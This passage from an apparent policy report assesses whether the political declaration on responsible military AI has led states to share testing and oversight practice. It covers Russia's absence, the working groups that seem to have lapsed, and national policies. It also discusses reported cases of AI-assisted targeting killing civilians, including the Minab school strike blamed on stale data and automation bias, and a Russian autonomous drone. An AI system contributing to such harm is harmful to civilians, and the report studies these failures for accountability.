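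Russia favours the Geneva expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission, which both work by consensus, so it can block any result. In its 2026 paper, it opposed creating an open-ended working group, partly because the UN was short of money. Russia's votes are therefore better explained by a desire for a veto than by a desire to be included. The Declaration's forum gave it neither a veto nor a role in drafting the text.

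The war in Ukraine is a simpler reason for Russia's absence, though Russian officials have not given it as their reason for staying out of the Declaration. Ukraine endorsed the text and briefed the plenary on its practice, and many other members were supplying it with weapons. Russia and these states would hardly have told each other how their drones fail. If Russia had joined, the other members would probably have stopped sharing anything useful.

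The content of the ten measures was probably not decisive for Russia, because much of it appears in Russia's own papers. But Russia does object to certain words. Its submission recommends making AI weapons more reliable, yet rejects "reliability" and "predictability" as terms for international discussion. This position has some logic, because a state can make its weapons more reliable without anyone else's approval, and a shared standard of reliability would allow other governments to criticise them.

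Russia acted on this objection at the Geneva expert group's last session in September 2026. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on a Washington Post investigation, Russian and American diplomats together cut the requirement that autonomous weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, as well as language on ethics and on human review of targets that an AI system had chosen. They did this in a closed meeting, without UN cameras or civil society observers. Russia and the United States each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

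Russia evidently has no principled objection to closed meetings in which it has a say. "Reliable" is also one of the Pentagon's five ethics principles for AI, from which the Declaration partly derives. By 2026 Russia and the United States, which wrote the Declaration, were on the same side of an argument about wording that the Declaration's supporters might have expected to divide them. *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the next month Russia rejected calls for an immediate ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

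Russia accepts best-practice exchange in principle. In the same 2026 paper, it said that nothing in Article 36 prevents states from voluntarily sharing best practice on legal reviews, one of the oversight group's subjects. It also listed confidence-building measures and knowledge exchange among possible topics for future talks. Its conditions were that sharing stay voluntary, as it is under the Declaration, and take place in a forum it regards as legitimate.

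### Exchange without the rivals

Before the plenary, Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made the obvious criticism in The Blaze that the most worrying armed forces were absent from the exchange. He still thought the State Department's effort commendable.

This matters partly because armed forces compete. Rigorous testing takes time, and a government that fears its enemy is skipping tests will be tempted to skip some too. The Dutch defence minister called this a "prisoner's dilemma" in A Coruña, and Jin used the same phrase to explain the Chinese and American refusals. The Declaration's members cannot solve this problem by reassuring one another, because the states they are worried about have not joined it. In January 2026 the Pentagon judged that moving too slowly was the greater risk, which shows how strong the competitive pressure can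 be.

Some dangers also arise only between rivals. Suppose an American and a Chinese drone boat meet in the South China Sea, and one loses its radio link and turns towards the other's escort ship. The escort's crew would want to know whether boats of that type turn for home when they lose contact or this one is attacking. A Portuguese official's advice on keeping good training records wouldn't help with that. The two navies would have to tell each other, at least in general terms, how their systems behave when something goes wrong.

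An exchange among partners could help prevent a different set of accidents, in which allied forces kill one another's troops by mistake. The risk arises because they share airspace, data and sometimes weapons. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both crew after the system classified the plane as an enemy missile. Better testing, training and communication between the two allies might have prevented this, but an agreement with Russia or China would not have.

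Partners' mistakes can also kill civilians and start or widen wars. Most of the Declaration's known endorsers buy most of their military AI, and many have little experience of testing it. Such a state may be more likely than China to field a badly tested system, even if a Chinese failure could do much more harm. Testing also benefits a military whatever its rivals do, because a program that marks tractors as tanks wastes its owner's ammunition. This weakens the prisoner's dilemma, but only for failures that hurt the user. Commanders have less selfish reason to test for errors that harm civilians rather than their own forces.

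Including China and Russia would probably have ruined the forum for exchanging practice, because Estonia or Japan would have said nothing about how their systems fail with Chinese and Russian officers present. Talks with rivals need a narrower agenda and fewer participants, and there has been some separate movement toward them. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though the channel may not cover military systems. In November, the Russian state outlet RT reported in *SCMP* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, that China, Russia and the United States were trying to agree an agenda for talks on AI and nuclear weapons. Like the agreement between Trump and Xi on human involvement, these steps came late, and it is too early to know whether they will lead to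 any exchange of practice.

Published practices can reach even states that would never join the Declaration. A Chinese or Russian engineer can read the Pentagon's test guidebook online, including its advice on monitors that detect when a model is failing. The United States would benefit if a rival's drones shut down safely after losing contact, but not if they became better at finding American tanks, and the same test method may improve both abilities. The Pentagon has evidently decided it can publish its general methods anyway.

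But the Pentagon wrote those documents for its own staff and contractors, and could have published them without the Declaration. To help outsiders, the working groups would have had to publish something of their own, such as a list of common failures or a test plan that a small ministry could use. A published warning about monitors that operators ignore would be as useful to China as to Portugal.

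## What the exchanges have produced, 2024 to 2026

None of the three working groups appears to have published such a list or test plan, or anything else. But it would be unfair to judge a forum for private conversation on documents alone, since it could also have held meetings, led governments to adopt new policies, or changed how armed forces work. Outsiders can see meetings most easily, but meetings matter little in themselves. The purpose was to change practice, which is much harder to observe. There is solid evidence for one meeting, in March 2024, but little for almost everything after it.

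### Meetings

After the plenary, the public record shows only one other meeting of the forum, a side event held alongside official United Nations sessions, apparently in October 2024. UN Web TV has a recording of just over 72 minutes. According to its description, the event was meant to explain how endorsing states were "putting principles into action" and how the Declaration was helping states benefit from military AI, so it was at least partly promotional. The description names no speaker, working group or finished piece of work, though the discussion may have been more specific.

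Even the date is uncertain. *Calendar of events for First Committee 2024* (2024), a schedule kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists more than two dozen events for that October, including South Korea's on REAIM, but not this one. The list was only indicative, so the omission is only weak evidence.

No working-group session has a publicly known date, place or list of participants. The best evidence that any took place is Austria's statement that it and Germany had "been facilitating" exchanges, which suggests that the oversight group worked for some months and was still active in early 2025. Germany described itself at the time as "actively engaged" in implementing the Declaration. No comparable statement seems to exist about the assurance group, which the United States helped to lead.

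Breaking Defense reported that the second plenary, due in 2025, was to be part of an indefinite series of annual conferences. Nine searches of the web, news sites and research papers found no record of the second plenary, a dated group session or a group document. The searches did not cover the State Department's website, which may have a notice.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Bruun and colleagues review the military AI diplomacy of 2025 in enough detail to record the postponement of a REAIM summit, but they mention the Declaration only as one of the initiatives in a UN report. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* covers events to mid-2025 and draws partly on its author's attendance at diplomatic meetings, but for the three working groups it cites a press report from March 2024. The United States did not mention the coming plenary in its 2025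 submission.

The second plenary therefore probably never happened, since some delegate or ministry would very likely have publicly mentioned another meeting the size of the first. But no government seems to have announced a cancellation either, so it is unclear whether anyone formally cancelled the meeting or the organisers just stopped planning it.

### Documents

None of the three groups is known to have produced a guide, standard or summary of its discussions. Secrecy is one possible reason. A simpler one may be that the plenary they were to report to never took place, which would have left them without a deadline or an audience.

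The Pentagon's toolkit and test guidebook don't fill the gap, since neither came from the groups.

Meanwhile, other bodies worked on the same subjects in public. According to Reaching Critical Will's calendar, the UN disarmament office planned an event on sharing information about legal reviews for 17 October 2024, and UNIDIR planned one on guidelines for national strategies on AI in security and defence for 25 October. The first overlaps with the oversight group's work, and the second would help any ministry writing its first policy.

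The 2023 REAIM summit asked an independent commission for recommendations to governments and others. The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, when the third summit should have taken place. Bruun and colleagues observe that the report let the REAIM process stay active despite the delay.

UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), which reports on regional consultations held in 2025, is the closest thing to what the assurance group might have written. It includes the results of a tabletop exercise in which participants discussed an imagined case of buying AI, using it and responding when something goes wrong. The report also sets out assurance priorities for buying electronic warfare systems, swarms of surveillance drones and decision-support software, and has a section on responsible procurement.

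A ministry that buys its AI could use all of this, and nobody had to reveal a flaw in a real weapon to produce it. The Declaration's groups could have produced something similar.

### National policies

Many armed forces have written rules for AI since 2023, and some of these rules resemble the Declaration's ten measures. Governments that say they wrote their rules because of the Declaration are much harder to find. Britain, Germany and France, which all endorsed it in 2023, are useful examples.

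Britain's directive on dependable AI came eight months after the plenary. The timing is consistent with some influence, but the directive implements ethical principles that the ministry had adopted in 2022, before the Declaration existed. In October 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) still called for mandatory testing and for transparency about how Britain puts military AI into use. By then the government planned to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030.

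Germany co-chaired the oversight group, so it had good reason to credit the Declaration. Its 2025 submission, printed in the United Nations report, listed the Declaration among the international efforts Germany supported. But for the rules its own armed forces follow, the submission cited humanitarian law, the guidelines of a federal data ethics commission and NATO's principles.

France's submission did not mention the Declaration, although the practices it recommended would satisfy much of the Declaration's text. France wanted armed forces to evaluate AI systems for defined uses and repeat the checks at suitable intervals. It also called for new legal reviews when a change could significantly alter a weapon's effects, for training before use, and for operators to report errors. France then proposed a single international process, possibly in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee,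 to help states exchange best practices, which the Declaration's forum was already supposed to be doing. France wanted companies, academics and all the main military powers involved, so it may have thought the existing forum too narrow.

The Declaration may still have had influence. Officials seldom record which conversation gave them an idea, and a submission to the UN is a diplomatic document rather than a history of national policy. The clearest sign that the Declaration's text spread is the borrowed wording in Israel's submission, though a government can borrow wording without changing its orders to troops.

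### NATO and the AI Partnership for Defense

Credit would be hard to assign even if more governments had published their reasons, because several organisations were spreading similar practices to the same ministries. Most of the known endorsers belong to NATO, which revised its AI strategy in 2024, and their officials meet through NATO whether or not the Declaration's groups meet.

In 2020 the Pentagon set up a separate channel, the AI Partnership for Defense, for defence ministries of friendly countries. Germany, which belongs to it, says members share best practice on putting AI ethics into effect, build frameworks for cooperation and coordinate their public messages. The Declaration's own forum has a similar role. The two also shared staff, including Matthew Johnson, who presented the Pentagon's toolkit at the plenary and worked for the office that ran the Partnership. Days after the plenary,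 he named the Declaration, the Partnership and the coming REAIM summit as reasons for optimism, according to Breaking Defense.

Suppose a Baltic defence ministry starts requiring suppliers in 2025 to state exactly what each AI system is for. The idea could have come from NATO's principles, a Partnership meeting, the toolkit's website or the assurance group. The official who drafted the rule may have seen it in all four and be unable to say which one influenced the rule.

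Bilateral deals let countries share material that no group of 58 states could. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data, according to Cole and Wilkinson. In return, Ukraine gets British help with research and development. A month later, Britain announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, partly to help their forces work together. All three countries have endorsed the Declaration, but both deals are separate from it.

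One way to separate the Declaration's influence from other influences is to look at endorsers with fewer other sources of advice, such as Malawi or Liberia. If one of them wrote its first test procedure after a working-group meeting, the Declaration would be a likely source. Another way is to trace distinctive wording. NATO's principles do not use the term "high-consequence applications", so a national rule built around it would probably derive from the Declaration. But these methods would detect only changes in written rules and procedures.

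### The Minab school strike

The most serious recent test of practice involves the United States, which wrote the Declaration. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press accounts citing US officials attribute the mistake to old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Cole and Wilkinson write that an algorithm reportedly identified the target and that human oversight failed to catch the error. They add that a UN fact-finding mission had "reasonable grounds to believe" the strike was a potential war crime.

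Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was to blame (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

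The press accounts and Palantir's denial could both be true. Suppose a target file describes a building as a barracks, and the building later becomes a school. Software that retrieves the file and ranks the building as a target is working as designed, and it might have done very well in tests. Whoever should have updated the file would be at fault, as would whoever approved the strike without checking it. Even if Palantir is right about its product, the Declaration would still apply, because several of its measures concern people.

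If the press accounts are accurate, American practice fell short of at least two measures. Ignoring warnings is hard to reconcile with appropriate care (measure E), and relying too much on a system is the automation bias that training should counter (measure G). It is less clear whether testing (measure I) would have exposed the problem, since that depends on whether the testers treated old data as part of the system's normal use. Senior oversight (measure C) may not have helped, since it covers development and deployment but not individual attacks.

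According to Newsweek, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours of the campaign, or roughly one every 86 seconds. Many people can check targets in parallel, so this doesn't mean that each one got 86 seconds of attention. With 50 people on duty around the clock, each of 1,000 targets would get 72 minutes of one person's time, and with ten people, about 14 minutes. Knowing how many people checked the targets, and what they had to check, would reveal more about American practice than anything in the directive.

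The United States could reply that wars fought without AI also involve terrible mistakes. In its 2025 submission, it argued that AI can make attacks more precise and reduce unintended ones. The Minab strike can't refute this, because an error rate can't be calculated from one case. Testing the claim would require comparing the share of mistaken strikes with and without the software, against similar targets and at a similar pace. The Pentagon may have some of these figures, but it has not published them.

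The strike casts doubt on the forum's assumption that a military with good written procedures will follow them under pressure and is therefore a good model for others. It cannot show that the exchange failed, because the United States was there mainly to teach these practices and had them in its own policies before the forum existed.

Minab is still a better test than the other recent cases that Cole and Wilkinson describe. Israel denies the allegations about its use of the Lavender targeting system in Gaza, and reports of that use had appeared by April 2024, probably before Israel endorsed the Declaration. A fully autonomous Russian drone reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, but Russia never endorsed the Declaration.

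The Pentagon's findings on Minab are also the kind of material the working groups were set up to discuss. Other governments would want to know how old the data was, what the operator saw on the screen and why the warnings had no effect. Britain has a particular interest because it relies on American military technology. A short account of what went wrong in the approval process would do little to help an enemy. It is not known whether the United States has given such an account to any other endorsing state.

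### The declaration on explosive weapons

Non-binding political declarations can produce public results. In November 2022, 83 states, including the United States, endorsed one on protecting civilians when armed forces use explosive weapons, such as bombs and artillery, in towns and cities. Like the AI declaration, it depends on governments to change their own military policies. Its members held a follow-up conference in Oslo in April 2024, a month after the AI plenary, and produced a workshop report.

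Non-governmental organisations also helped turn the declaration on explosive weapons into specific tasks. INEW, a network of such organisations that has campaigned on the subject since 2011, published an implementation guide, *Political Declaration on the Use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2024). It covers reviewing national policy, limiting the use and effects of the weapons, collecting data and assisting victims. Seven months later, INEW co-organised a UN side event on the declaration with Ireland, Norway, Costa Rica and the UN disarmament office.

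| | AI Declaration | Explosive weapons declaration | REAIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known support | 58 states | 83 states in November 2022 | 63 states for the 2024 text, 35 for the 2026 text |
| Large meetings after the first text | Plenary in 2024; no record of a second | Follow-up conference in 2024 | Summits in 2024 and 2026 |
| Documents after the first text | None known from the groups | Workshop report; INEW's guide | Two further texts; an independent commission's report |
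| Role of outsiders | A few guest speakers | Help to organise events and write guidance | Take part in the summits |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI Declaration. People can see a destroyed hospital and count the casualties, but they can't tell from the damage whether software helped choose the target. INEW cites data that civilians make up 90% of the victims when armed forces use explosive weapons in populated areas. The campaign on explosive weapons also began more than a decade earlier, and its subject involves fewer technical secrets.

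Conferences and reports don't prove that either text has protected anyone, since a government can attend every meeting and still shell towns. But the explosive weapons declaration has given outsiders something to hold governments to, because a campaigner can take INEW's guide to a defence ministry and ask which of its steps the ministry has taken. The AI Declaration offers campaigners only its ten measures, most of which leave the ministry to decide what is appropriate.

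### The case for private results

The best defence of the Declaration's forum is that its benefits were never meant to be public. For example, an official from a small ministry might have heard at a meeting that another country's drone software failed after a camera change, and then added a question about cameras to the next contract. Nobody outside the ministry would know about that success.

This defence explains why the content of the exchanges is missing, but it explains the missing dates less well. Secretive defence partnerships often announce a meeting or trial and withhold the results, as the members of AUKUS did with their trial of autonomous vehicles. A notice that test engineers from 20 countries had met in Lisbon for two days would endanger nobody. Governments that want credit for responsible behaviour also have a reason to publish such notices.

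Outsiders could test the defence without learning how any weapon performs. Several endorsing states, including Canada, Germany and Sweden, have freedom-of-information laws, and they could more easily grant a request for agendas and attendance lists than one for test results. Parliamentary committees and national auditors could ask for more in private.

| Evidence | If the exchange worked | If it lapsed |
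| --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting records | Regular sessions, with engineers and lawyers as well as diplomats | A few calls in 2024 and early 2025, then nothing |
| Test and legal review manuals from before and after 2024 | New steps that match the groups' discussions, with drafts that mention them | No change, or changes taken from NATO or Pentagon texts |
| Contracts for military AI | Endorsers start asking for test conditions, versions and error counts | Endorsers ask for no more than similar states outside the forum |
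| Interviews with officials from small ministries | They can name a procedure they changed and where the idea came from | They remember a presentation about the toolkit |

The contracts would probably be the most informative evidence of what the exchanges have changed. Officials have reasons to praise meetings they attended, and a ministry can publish a manual that nobody reads. A requirement to hand over test conditions or lose the sale directly affects a supplier.
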